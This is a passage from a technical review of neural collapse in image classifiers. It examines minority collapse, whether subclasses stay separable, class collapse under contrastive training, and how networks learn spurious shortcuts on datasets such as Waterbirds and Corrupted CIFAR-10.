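The squared loss leads to a different kind of minority collapse. According to Hong and Ling, Dang and colleagues (2023) found a separate threshold for each class under this loss, which depends on the class's size and the penalties. The simplest case has no biases and one linear layer on top of free features. If the loss is half the squared error, the optimal score for the correct label is

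max(0, 1 − Nλ_Z/√n_k),

where n_k is the size of the class, and all other scores are zero. The class vectors are at right angles, and larger classes have longer classifier vectors. With N = 3,000 and λ_Z = 0.002, a class of 500 images gets a score of 0.73 and a class of 100 gets 0.40. Once λ_Z reaches √n_k/N, the vectors of class k are zero. Rare classes then become indistinguishable because each has separately shrunk to nothing, and this can happen to a single rare class.

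### Contrastive learning and empty classes

*Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to contrastive learning, which trains the features without a classifier. The loss is lower when the network places an image close to a "positive" example of the same class and far from several "negative" examples. Nguyen and colleagues treat the features as free vectors of length at most 1 and prove that each class collapses to a point for any class proportions. They also prove that, when there is one large class and several equally small ones, the features of all the small classes merge once the imbalance passes a finite threshold. The threshold depends on the number of classes, the number of negative examples and the loss function.

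This setting comes closest to a theorem about subgroups, because the classes need not be the labels in the dataset. When contrastive learning uses no labels, the positive example is usually an altered copy of the same image, and the classes in the theorem are hidden clusters whose members can serve as positives for one another. If "waterbird on land" were such a cluster, it would count as a rare class. The merger theorem still would not cover Waterbirds, because it requires one large group and Waterbirds has two. Ordinary supervised training also does not treat the groups as classes.

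Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, change the loss instead. They average the loss within each class and then across classes, so every class counts equally. They prove that when features and classifier vectors have length 1, this loss reaches its minimum at the standard balanced arrangement, whatever the class sizes. To check this, they trained a ResNet-18 with the class-averaged cross-entropy on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest. The average cosine between a classifier vector and the means of other classes was −0.109, compared with −0.111 in theory.

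Li and colleagues also trained a network on the same data with the ordinary average, using a binary version of cross-entropy. The cosines between different classes ranged from about −0.3 among the largest classes to about 0.1 among the smallest. The small classes had moved closer together but were still far from merging. These runs used no weight decay, so the result fits the theory that a strong penalty causes the merger.

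Li and colleagues also consider classes that have a classifier vector but no training images. At the minimum of the loss, the vectors of these empty classes coincide and lie at right angles to those of the other classes. They see this as the practical meaning of an infinite imbalance ratio, since no real class has infinitely many images. An empty group within a class differs because it leaves no classifier vector unused. If Waterbirds had no training images of waterbirds on land, the classification of such a bird would depend entirely on how the network's features generalise to it.

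### Two labels leave nothing to merge with

Waterbirds and CelebA have two labels each, so each has at most one minority class, and a single small class has no other small class to merge with. Nor can the two classifier vectors become one without vanishing. At any optimum of the penalised cross-entropy model, the derivative with respect to w_k is zero, which gives

λ_W w_k = (1/N) Σ_i (1[y_i = k] − p_ik) h_i,

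where p_ik is the probability that the model gives to label k for example i. Summed over k, the terms in brackets cancel for every example, so the classifier vectors add up to zero. With two labels, w_1 = −w_2. The vectors always point in opposite directions, and they can coincide only if both are zero.

The only remaining way for the two classes to merge is therefore complete collapse. Without biases, this begins at λ_Z = 1/√(2N), however unequal the classes are. For the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds, the threshold is 0.0102, roughly 300 times the value in Hong and Ling's ordinary experiments. Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that, in the limit of weak penalties, two classes keep the balanced arrangement at any imbalance ratio. The squared loss is an exception because it could in principle shrink the waterbird class to zero, but it would shrink the whole class, not just the waterbirds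 on land.

MultiNLI has enough labels for two small classes, but they are equally common.

Groups inside a class don't meet the conditions for minority collapse either. The calculation that gave √n_B/N relied on moving two classifier vectors in opposite directions, but two groups with the same label share a single vector. They merge because they have the same label, however weak the penalty is, and they would still merge if the minority made up half of the class.

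### The four Waterbirds groups as four classes

Suppose instead that each Waterbirds group had its own label, giving four classes of 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 images. The theorems assume two class sizes, so as a rough approximation we can average the two large groups to about 2,278 images and the two small ones to 120, which gives an imbalance ratio of 19. The small classes then merge at λ_Z = √120/4,795 = 0.0023, and complete collapse occurs at λ_Z = 0.0100.

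The two classes that merge are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, which differ in both bird and background but are both rare. In theory, ordinary training on two labels leads to a different merger.

| Training labels | Groups that merge | Effect on training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bird type (two labels) | Waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water; landbirds on water with landbirds on land | None; all groups can be classified correctly |
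| Group (four labels), penalty above the first threshold | Landbirds on water with waterbirds on land | The model cannot tell the two rare groups apart |

Neither merger combines waterbirds on land with landbirds on land, the group that shares their background and has the label they would wrongly receive. So even if minority collapse applied to groups, it would not place the minority at the wrong class mean.

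The training results of Sagawa and colleagues are also evidence that the two rare groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, did not merge. If their features were identical, the network would have to give both groups the same label, but it classified every training image correctly.

With weak penalties, giving the four groups separate labels would push the features of the rare groups apart. At a ratio of 19, SELI predicts an angle of 77 degrees between the classifier vectors of the two small classes but 137 degrees between their features, the widest feature angle between any two of the four classes. A paper that measured only the classifier vectors might report that the rare groups were approaching each other, even though their features were further apart than in a balanced dataset.

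### What carries over

Within-class collapse does apply to groups, because it depends only on the label. Minority collapse can also affect groups indirectly when a dataset has several rare labels. If two rare bird species merged, birds of both species would merge whatever their background. None of the thresholds depends on the imbalance between groups.

The rest of the argument is by analogy, and the best version starts from the fact that a feature that helps with only a few examples lowers the average loss only a little. In Waterbirds, only the 240 training images with the unusual background require the network to recognise the bird. If weight decay makes bird features harder to learn, the network might rely mostly on the background for the same reason that the layer-peeled model stops separating small classes. But none of these theorems accounts for some features being harder to learn than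 others. We would also need to explain how the network fitted all 240 exceptions. It may have learned something about them that does not generalise, but the theorems do not cover test images.

Remedies for class imbalance do not necessarily correct imbalance between subgroups within a class. Averaging the loss class by class, as Li and colleagues do, gives each waterbird image about 3.3 times the weight of a landbird image, but waterbirds on land still contribute only 5% of their class's weight.

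The two problems are easy to confuse because "minority group" can mean a small class or, in work on spurious attributes, a small subgroup inside a class. Hong and Ling write in their abstract that in minority collapse "the feature vectors of the minority groups collapse to one single vector", although their theorems are about classes. The meaning is clear in their paper, which does not divide classes any further. But if "minority groups" is read as subgroups, the sentence describes a result that nobody has proved. The word "imbalanced" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the sizes of classes or of subgroups.

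## Can subclasses still be told apart after their class has collapsed?

In the unconstrained feature model, subgroups of a class coincide only in the limit. Real training stops earlier, and a low NC1 shows only that the remaining spread within classes is small, so subgroups may still be distinguishable within it. Researchers have mostly studied this using subclasses, meaning any natural subdivisions of a labelled class. Subclasses often remain separable after ordinary classification training, but supervised contrastive training can remove much more of the difference between them.

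### Ten classes under five labels

Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five by pairing airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels for about 350 epochs. NC1 and NC2, calculated for the merged classes, fell as they do in ordinary neural collapse.

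To look inside the merged classes, they measured the average squared distance between the features of every two original classes i and j:

D_ij = average of ‖h − h′‖² over all h in class i and all h′ in class j.

Images of the same original class drew together first, and the two classes under each label approached each other later. Even after the training error had reached zero, two airplanes were closer to each other than an airplane was to a dog, although airplanes and dogs shared a label. The labels alone therefore did not determine the features. The difference in distance remained when Yang and colleagues extended training to 1,000 epochs.

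They then tested whether it was large enough to recover the ten classes without using the original labels.

1. They reduced the features of each merged class to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for visualising high-dimensional data.
2. They split each merged class into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. They used the ten clusters as labels and trained a linear classifier on the full features.
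4. They measured its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, matching clusters to class names in whichever way gave the best result.

The accuracy was above 93%, about the same as for a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the two classes under each label had merged, a classifier could at best identify the label and guess between its two classes, which would give about 50%. t-SNE can produce clusters in data that has none, but such clusters would not match the original classes on new images.

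### How NC1 can be small while subclasses stay separable

NC1 compares the spread within classes with the distance between classes. Whether two subclasses can be told apart depends instead on how far apart they are relative to the spread within each. Yang and colleagues measure this with the mean squared distance ratio, which divides the average squared distance between representations from different subclasses of the same class by the average within a single subclass. A ratio near 1 means there is no subclass structure.

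Suppose two classes have means at +5 and −5 on a line, and each has two equally common subclasses. The table describes the class at +5, and the other class is its mirror image.

| Subclass means | Standard deviation within each subclass | NC1 | Mean squared distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 201 |
| 4.999 and 5.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000002 | 201 |
| Both 5 | 0.1005 | 0.0002 | 1 |

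The first and last rows have the same NC1. In the first row, the subclasses are 20 standard deviations apart, so a threshold at 5 separates them almost perfectly, while in the last row they are indistinguishable. The middle row has an NC1 10,000 times lower than the first, yet its subclasses are just as separable. So no NC1 above zero can rule out subclass structure. For example, Wu and Mondelli found a low NC1 after grouping the MNIST digits under three labels, but the digits could still have been distinguishable.

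The unconstrained feature model suggests why subclass structure might last. Once the classifier vectors have stopped turning, the norm penalty shrinks all differences by the same factor in directions that don't affect the classifier's output, so the class gets smaller but keeps its shape in those directions. This is only a deduction from the model, and the shrinking preserves subclass structure only if earlier training has produced some.

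### Does the remaining difference affect predictions?

Such small differences barely affect the existing classifier. If the difference between the two labels' scores is again twice the position on the line, the probability of the wrong label in the first row of the table is about 0.00004 for one subclass and 0.00006 for the other. If the subclasses differed only at right angles to the classifier vectors, their scores would be identical.

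The difference can matter in last-layer retraining, where someone keeps the features and fits a new linear classifier. The new classifier needs a weight of 50 in the first row and 5,000 in the second to give the average member of each subclass a probability of 0.993 for its correct subclass. A penalty on large weights could prevent the classifier from telling the subclasses apart, unless someone rescaled the features first. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the linear classifier was able to tell them apart.

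The remaining differences between subclasses could also affect the original classifier indirectly. If a network still responds differently to two subclasses, it may place new images of them in different parts of the feature space, even though the features of their training images nearly coincide.

### Which subclasses stay apart

Whether subclasses can still be told apart depends heavily on how different they look. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, each containing five related classes. Bicycles and motorcycles overlapped in the last layer, but they stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs overlapped with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues grouped the 100 classes at random instead, the subclasses separated much more clearly.

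They also split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two, giving 20 training labels. The features first formed ten clusters by image content. Late in training the two halves of each class moved apart, but a trace of the ten-class structure remained. In both experiments, image content shaped the features before the labels did.

The architecture matters too. DenseNet-121 kept the ten classes separate when trained with five labels, but VGG-18 did not separate them even early in training. Yang and colleagues could not explain the exception. Learning rate and weight decay also affected how clearly the subclasses separated. The ResNet-18 result therefore shows only that subclass structure can survive collapse.

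### A theorem about how subclasses separate

Yang and colleagues also prove that a simple network can separate subclasses that share a label. Their data consist of four clusters of equal size. Each example is its cluster's mean plus Gaussian noise, and the four means have equal length and are at right angles to each other. Clusters 1 and 2 have the label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 have the label −1. The network has one hidden layer and adds up its hidden units to produce the output f. Gradient descent trains only the first layer, using the loss −yf/2, where y is the label.

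The theorem states that, after a certain number of steps, two examples from cluster 1 are much closer together in the hidden layer than an example from cluster 1 and one from cluster 2. This difference comes from the random starting weights. About a quarter of the hidden units start with a positive response to cluster 1 and a negative response to cluster 2. These signs do not change during the steps the theorem covers, and the units' responses depend much more on the cluster means than on the noise in individual examples, so the units continue to distinguish the clusters.

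This explains how subclass structure can arise, but not why it survives. The proof covers a limited number of training steps, while the hidden units' inputs are still small. The loss has no minimum and there is no weight decay, so the setting has no equivalent of the terminal phase. The theorem also describes a limit rather than a practical network. With the example parameters that Yang and colleagues suggest, one of the proof's conditions holds only when the input has more than 10⁹⁰ dimensions.

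In simulations with eight clusters and a two-layer network, the mean squared distance ratio increased with the number of input dimensions and hidden units, and was lower for similar subclasses. Changing the weight decay made no difference over the 1,000 training steps.

### Class collapse in supervised contrastive training

In supervised contrastive training, an image's positive examples are the other images with the same label. Class collapse is the merging of each class's representations under this loss.

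In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) prove that class collapse harms the recognition of subclasses. If every training image of a class has the same feature vector, then with enough data the feature vectors of new images from that class are close to it too. A classifier that compares an image with the average features of two subclasses of that class then gives them almost equal probability. Chen and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if the classifier gives the right subclass at least γ times the probability of the wrong one, where γ is greater than 1. The error therefore approaches 100%, although choosing the likelier subclass would be right about 50% of the time.

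To measure the loss of information, researchers trained networks on broad labels, froze the networks and fitted a linear classifier to the true subclass labels. The table's fourth column gives the accuracy expected from always getting the broad label right and picking one of its subclasses at random, which equals the number of broad labels divided by the number of subclasses.

| Dataset | Training labels | Subclasses | Accuracy if subclasses had merged | Supervised contrastive training | With Chen and colleagues' additions |
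|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 10 | 20% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 20% | 51.8% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 100 | 20% | 56.1% | 65.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 67 | 200 | 34% | 43.9% | 49.6% |

The additions are a loss term, which spreads out images of the same class, and features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. On CIFAR-10 the loss term alone raised accuracy to 77.1%. Supervised contrastive training therefore lost a lot of subclass information, but on every dataset it kept more than it would have if the subclasses had merged completely, and on MNIST it kept nearly all of it.

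### Why merging can extend to new images

Chen and colleagues' theorem requires enough data for collapse on the training images to carry over to new ones. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* that, for a linear model, collapse may not carry over when the input has far more dimensions than there are training examples. Each example in their data combines a class feature, a subclass feature, an irrelevant feature such as the background, and noise. Every solution that minimises the supervised contrastive loss merges the subclasses on the training set, but some still separate them on new data.

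A small example shows how subclasses can merge on the training set but remain distinguishable on new images. Let one input coordinate be the subclass s, which is +1 or −1, and let each of n training images have its own noise coordinate, which is 1 for that image and 0 for all others. Suppose the feature weights the subclass coordinate by 1 and the noise coordinate of image i by −s_i. The feature is then s_i − s_i = 0 for every training image, so the subclasses have merged. A new image has its noise in a different coordinate, which has weight 0, so its feature equals its subclass.

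This solution needs squared weights that add up to n + 1. Setting all the weights to zero gives the same result on the training images, but it also merges new images. Xue and colleagues similarly prove that, in their model, the solution with the smallest weights among all those that minimise the loss merges the subclasses on new data too, to the point where no linear classifier can usefully distinguish them.

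Gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and Xue and colleagues conjecture that this bias eventually removes the subclass feature. They prove that gradient descent learns the feature early in training under certain conditions, but their evidence that it later loses the feature is experimental. They trained a ResNet-18 with supervised contrastive loss on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 and tested how well a linear classifier could recognise the 100 subclasses. Test accuracy on the subclasses rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the superclasses did not fall. With supervised contrastive loss alone, subclass accuracy was 26.1%, not far above the 20% that complete merging would allow. Adding an unsupervised contrastive loss raised it to 41.4%.

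This looks very different from Yang and colleagues' 1,000-epoch result, but the experiments differed in more than the loss. Yang and colleagues paired unrelated classes, such as airplanes and dogs, whereas the CIFAR-100 superclasses contain similar classes, some of which also merged in ordinary training. The training method matters even on the same dataset, since Chen and colleagues measured 56.1% on CIFAR-100 after supervised contrastive training with dropout and a cross-entropy term.

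### When the loss prevents class collapse

In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) work out exactly when a mixture of supervised and unsupervised contrastive loss avoids class collapse. They treat the features as free vectors of length 1 and assume balanced classes. Let α be the share of the unsupervised loss, m the number of classes and τ the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. With many images per class, the optimum avoids collapse if and only if

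α > m / (m − 1 + e^(m/((m − 1)τ))).

For ten classes, the threshold is 0.549 at τ = 0.5 and 0.804 at τ = 0.9. At the common setting of τ = 0.1 it is below 0.001, so even a very small share of unsupervised loss is enough. The within-class variance that Lee and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 closely matched the theory.

But avoiding collapse does not guarantee that subclasses are separable. In Lee and colleagues' optimal arrangement, any two images of the same class are equally far apart, whether or not they belong to the same subclass. The mean squared distance ratio is then 1, as in the last row of the line example. The underlying problem, which Chen and colleagues had already identified, is that if the network is flexible enough, swapping the feature vectors of two images with the same label leaves the loss unchanged. The loss can therefore spread a class out without putting similar images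 near each other, so something else has to group them. Data augmentation was crucial in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where removing it lowered subclass accuracy by 35.4 percentage points.

A small within-class variance does not necessarily make features much less useful. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-100) and tested its features on 11 other datasets. With only a supervised loss, the within-class variance was 0.014, on a scale where the total variance is at most 1, and average accuracy was 68.0%. The best mixture of supervised and unsupervised losses had a variance of 0.133 and an accuracy of 69.1%. However, they measured the variance at the output of an extra network that they removed before the accuracy tests, so the tested features may have been less collapsed.

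### Class hierarchies, species and topology

Later studies measured other structure that the training labels do not require. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained networks on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and compared the distances between classes in the networks' features with their distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The networks learned broad categories first. A ResNet-50 reached 95% of its final accuracy on three broad categories after 6 epochs, compared with 64 epochs for random groupings of the same sizes. The correlation between feature distances and WordNet distances peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. Subclass accuracy rose and fell similarly in Xue and colleagues' experiment, but the WordNet correlation concerns relations between labelled classes, not differences within one.

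Variation within a class does not always shrink to a small remainder. In *BIOCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 214 million images of organisms by matching each image to its species name and biological classification. Differences between life stages and between sexes remained clear, although the labels did not mention them. These differences lay almost at right angles to the differences between species, and larger training sets made the life stages and sexes easier to separate. Gu and colleagues prove that, when species are well separated, the direction of within-species variation matters more to the loss than its size. Variation at right angles to the differences between species does little to make species harder to tell apart, so removing it would reduce the loss only slightly.

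A topological study gives less reason to expect stable subclasses. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on four image datasets. They split each class into two random halves, calculated the correlations between hidden units for each half, and compared summaries of the resulting networks of connections. On CIFAR-10, NC1 in the last hidden layer fell from 21.3 to 0.034, while the difference between the halves grew to 61 times its initial value. Across the four datasets, the difference grew by a factor of between 14 and 242.

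Correlations ignore scale, so this method can detect patterns in very small remaining variation. Two random halves of a large class contain almost the same mix of subclasses, so they should give similar results if stable subclasses dominate that variation. The growing difference between the halves therefore suggests that the variation became less regular, although Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto did not test subclasses directly.

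Part of the growth came from hidden units that were inactive for every image of a class, which leaves their correlations undefined. After excluding most of these units, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto still found 47- to 217-fold growth on three of the datasets. On CIFAR-100, this exclusion left only 161 of 4,096 units, so that result is less reliable.

### Rare subclasses and misleading backgrounds

Most of these experiments used subclasses of equal size. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, each label covered 5,000 training images from each original class. In the Waterbirds dataset, by contrast, only about 5% of the training images of waterbirds show them on land. With groups that unequal, k-means might split the majority in two instead of finding the minority. Average accuracy over all subclasses can also stay high when a rare one has merged with the rest.

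Chen and colleagues tested a version of CIFAR-100 with subclasses of unequal size. Accuracy after supervised contrastive training fell from 56.1% on the ordinary version to 49.8% on this one. Accuracy for a contrastive method that used no labels fell from 60.5% to 56.4%. Much of the decline therefore probably comes from having fewer examples of the rare subclasses, rather than from class collapse.

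Spurious attributes could draw a subclass's features towards the wrong class. A waterbird in a forest, for example, has the same kind of background as most landbirds. These experiments did not test this, because airplanes and dogs shared a label but neither looked like the typical member of another label. Xue and colleagues include backgrounds in their theoretical model, but each background is equally common under both labels, so it does not help predict the label.

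## What happens to the features when subgroups differ by a spurious attribute?

Two studies tracked neural collapse during training on biased data, and their results seem to conflict. In one, the minority examples kept the network from collapsing. In the other, the network memorised every example and came close to full collapse, but the bias in that study was wrong labels rather than a misleading background.

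### Two stages of training on Corrupted CIFAR-10

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, used Corrupted CIFAR-10, a version of the ten-class photograph set in which each class usually has its own kind of image damage, such as blur, frost or noise. The damage is the spurious attribute, and it matches the label in 95% of the training images. The other 5%, about 250 images per class, are the minority examples. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a small image network, with ordinary cross-entropy for 500 epochs and tracked measures of NC1, NC2 and NC3.

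On the undamaged CIFAR-10 all three measures converged to zero. On the biased version, training went through two stages.

- Until about epoch 60, accuracy on majority examples rose quickly and all three measures fell fast. The network was arranging its features by type of damage, which nearly always gives away the label.
- After that, the majority examples had almost no error left, so the remaining loss came from the minority. The network reduced this loss to zero as well, but accuracy on minority examples stayed low and the collapse measures stopped falling.

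Wang and colleagues found the same two stages on Colored MNIST, where the colour of a digit usually matches its label, and on Dogs & Cats, where most cats are dark and most dogs are bright. On Dogs & Cats the first stage lasted until about epoch 90. Because that dataset has only two labels, its classifier vectors point in opposite directions whatever the network learns, so a low NC2 is uninformative.

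Dogs & Cats shows the low minority accuracy most clearly, because its test set contains only minority examples. After ordinary training with 5% minority examples, accuracy was 76.6%. With 1% it was 52.0%, barely better than guessing. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, overall test accuracy was 39.5% with 5% minority examples and 17.1% with 0.5%. Wang and colleagues describe this test set as half majority and half minority, which is hard to believe, because 17.1% overall would then mean at most 34% on the majority, which the network had learned almost perfectly. If each class instead had all ten kinds of damage equally often, 39.5% overall would correspond to about 33% on the minority.

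### Why the shortcut comes first

Wang and colleagues explain the order of the two stages from the gradient of the loss. In each step, gradient descent moves the classifier vector w_k towards

Σ_i (1 − p_ik) h_i,

summed over the training examples of class k, where p_ik is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It also moves w_k away from the features of other classes. Early on, every example has about the same p_ik, so the majority supplies 95% of the pull and w_k turns towards the majority's features. The features of all examples then move in response to a classifier that has already learned the damage.

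The same formula, however, implies the balance later reverses. Suppose the majority has reached p = 0.99 while the minority is still at 0.1. For every 100 images, the weights add up to 95 × 0.01 = 0.95 for the majority and 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 for the minority, which now supplies 83% of the total. The gradient therefore explains why the network learns the shortcut first, but not why it fails to unlearn it. Based on the stall in the curves, Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to the scarcity of minority examples and the stability of the feature space the network has already built.

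A group whose features stay apart from the rest of its class can cause such a stall. In the earlier example, with majority groups at +5 and −5 and minority groups at +1 and −1, the training error is already zero, but NC1 is 0.016 and cannot fall further until the groups within each class move together.

### Which images the collapse measures describe

Wang and colleagues label their accuracy curves as test accuracy but do not say which images they used to compute NC1 to NC3. If they used training images, the stall is evidence against the first claim, that the training features of subgroups merge, at least within 500 epochs. If they used test images, the stall shows only that the features of new minority images remain scattered, which can happen even if the training features have collapsed completely.

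Wang and colleagues more likely computed the measures on training images than on test images. They define the measures for "training samples", and on undamaged CIFAR-10 the measures converged to zero, which would be surprising on test images because collapse usually carries over poorly to them. However, they plot the measures next to test accuracy and use both to explain poor generalisation, which could suggest test images.

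The separate curves for majority and minority examples are also ambiguous, because Wang and colleagues give formulas for whole classes and do not say whether each curve uses the mean of the whole class or the mean of the subset. With subset means, the majority could score close to zero however far away the minority was. The experiment supports at most the conclusion that something about the minority examples remained uncollapsed after the network had fitted them.

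### Why the groups separate early

The separation of groups in the first stage has a firmer theoretical basis. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) analyse a two-layer network trained with squared loss on labels +1 and −1. Each input is the sum of a core feature that defines the class, a spurious feature, and noise. The feature vectors are orthogonal. The analysis relies on an earlier result that such networks behave almost like linear models at the start of training.

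In this early period, the contribution of each feature to the network's output grows in proportion to time. For a class c, the core feature v_c contributes an amount proportional to

‖v_c‖² n_c/n,

where n_c is the number of examples in the class and n the number in the whole training set. The spurious feature v_s contributes an amount proportional to

‖v_s‖² (n_{c,s} − n_{c′,s})/n,

where n_{c,s} and n_{c′,s} are the numbers of examples with that spurious feature in class c and in the other class. Both contributions point towards the label c. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so a background that is equally common in both classes contributes nothing.

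The table illustrates the effect using the group sizes of Waterbirds. It treats waterbirds as the positive class, sets all feature lengths to 1, and omits noise and a term that is the same for every example of a class.

| Group | From the bird | From the background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +0.23 | +0.18 | +0.41 |
| Waterbird on land | +0.23 | −0.72 | −0.49 |
| Landbird on land | −0.77 | −0.72 | −1.49 |
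| Landbird on water | −0.77 | +0.18 | −0.59 |

Changing the background moves the output by 0.90, almost as much as changing the bird (1.00). Waterbirds on land are the only group whose output has the wrong sign. A background feature of length 2 would have four times the effect, bringing the total for landbirds on water to −0.04, which barely has the correct sign. These numbers are only illustrative, because the standard Waterbirds network is much deeper and is pretrained on other photographs. They are consistent with the very low worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues found on both training and test images after one epoch.

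Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the core feature contributes to the output once the nearly linear model has converged. The limit depends on the ratio of each feature's noise to its length, written R_s for the spurious feature and R_c for the core feature. For majority examples, the core feature contributes at most about √2 R_s/R_c. If the ratio for the background is a tenth of the bird's, this is 0.14, on a scale where the target is 1. The result requires classes of equal size and minority groups whose share of the data shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

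They trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on a five-class version of Colored MNIST in which 99.5% of the images in each class had the same colour. Up to the second epoch, colour alone determined the output almost completely, and simple clustering of the outputs separated the majority from the minority groups. They found similar separation on Waterbirds.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues measured separation in the network's output, not in its last-layer features. The output is a linear function of the features, so two groups with different outputs must have different features, but two groups with the same output may also have different features. Once the network has fitted every training example, all groups in a class have nearly the same output, so their outputs don't show whether their features have merged. The theorems therefore show that the groups' features start out separate, but not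 whether they stay separate.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues argue informally that the network keeps the spurious feature and later overfits the few minority examples, because the feature has already brought the loss on the majority close to zero and little pressure remains to remove it. One of their observations supports this. In a nine-class subset of ImageNet, a network learned within the first epochs to associate green leaves with insects. Heat maps of the image regions that drove its predictions showed that it still relied on the leaves at the end of training.

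### The XOR model

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study how a network that is not close to linear learns a shortcut, and they follow it through more of training. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal (the XOR function). Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to learn the combination. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a minority of examples, whose share is λ. The remaining numbers are noise.

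They train both layers of a two-layer network by stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss, with new examples at every step. They prove that if λ is much smaller than 1/log d, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows. This holds after as many steps as the same kind of network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

The proof follows the two features through training.

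1. The weights on the shortcut and on the XOR signal both start to grow at a rate proportional to their size. The shortcut weight also gets a constant push in each step, which is about √d times larger than the corresponding push on the signal. It therefore soon dominates.
2. The network now classifies almost all majority examples correctly. Their gradients shrink, and with them most of the pressure to learn anything else. The signal weights almost stop growing.

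The shortcut stops growing when the network's confidence in it equals 1 − λ, which is how often the shortcut is right. With 5% minority examples, the network then gives the shortcut's label a probability of about 0.95, even on minority examples, where that label is wrong. The network makes these confident errors even though the training features have not collapsed.

When λ is a constant rather than vanishing, the evidence is weaker. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a single idealised neuron whose shortcut weight has reached this balance. The signal then grows at the rate

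R = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ).

The factor of 2 arises because the minority and majority examples contribute equally. There are fewer minority examples, but their larger gradients make up the difference. If the signal weight starts at 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 18 units of time for λ = 0.05 and about 59 for λ = 0.01, so with a minority one fifth the size, it takes about three times as long.

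In simulations with d = 100, networks learned XOR when λ was large enough and eventually classified both groups perfectly, but they also kept the shortcut. Some neurons came to respond mainly to the XOR signal and others mainly to the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar present this as preliminary evidence, and their theorem does not cover it. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports the same pattern from earlier experiments, in which networks formed separate subnetworks for the core and spurious features and kept the spurious feature after fully learning the core one.

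### What a retained shortcut does to the class means

If some neurons still respond to the background, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water have different last-layer features, even when the network classifies both correctly. To see how much this could matter, suppose the first coordinate of the features is the core signal (+1 for waterbirds, −1 for landbirds) and the second is the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). Each class has 95% of its examples on its usual background.

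Waterbirds on water are at (1, 1), waterbirds on land are at (1, −1), and the waterbird mean is at (1, 0.9). The landbird mean is at (−1, −0.9). A waterbird on land is 1.90 from its own class mean and 2.00 from the landbird mean, although the first coordinate alone would classify it without error. NC1 is only 0.023, so a network that kept its shortcut at this strength would look nearly collapsed even with its minority examples almost equally far from both class means.

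If the background coordinate were a third as strong, the two distances would be 0.63 and 2.00, and NC1 would be 0.0008. The distance of minority training examples from their class mean therefore depends on how strongly the network retains the shortcut relative to the core feature.

The XOR model cannot show whether the shortcut would eventually fade in the terminal phase. The network keeps receiving new examples, so it never memorises a fixed training set. Its training also lacks weight decay, the term that slowly merges the groups in the unconstrained feature model.

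### Wrong labels in medical images

In *Evaluating the Fairness of Neural Collapse in Medical Image Classification*, Mouheb, Elbatel and colleagues (2024) simulated a different kind of bias, under-diagnosis, in which doctors miss a disease more often in some patients than in others. They used three datasets of images labelled healthy or unhealthy: PAPILA (photographs of the retina), HAM10000 (skin lesions) and CheXpert (chest X-rays). They divided the patients in each dataset into two groups and relabelled a random 25% of the second group's unhealthy images as healthy in the training and validation sets. They left the test labels unchanged.

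The resulting share of wrong labels varied widely. The last two columns follow from the group sizes and disease rates that Mouheb and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Group with wrong labels | Wrong labels among all images | Wrong labels among images labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Women | 3.1% | 4% |
| PAPILA | Patients aged 60 or over | 4.5% | 5% |
| HAM10000 | Women | 1.3% | 2% |
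| HAM10000 | Patients aged 60 or over | 1.9% | 2% |
| CheXpert | Women | 9.4% | 52% |
| CheXpert | Non-white patients | 5.0% | 37% |

The CheXpert figures are so high because 91% of the dataset's images are unhealthy. In the experiment with women, more than half of the images labelled healthy came from the unhealthy class.

For each of the six combinations, Mouheb and colleagues trained models on either the correct or the biased labels, with ten random seeds. They compared models saved early in training with models trained for 200 epochs, and measured NC1 on training and test images.

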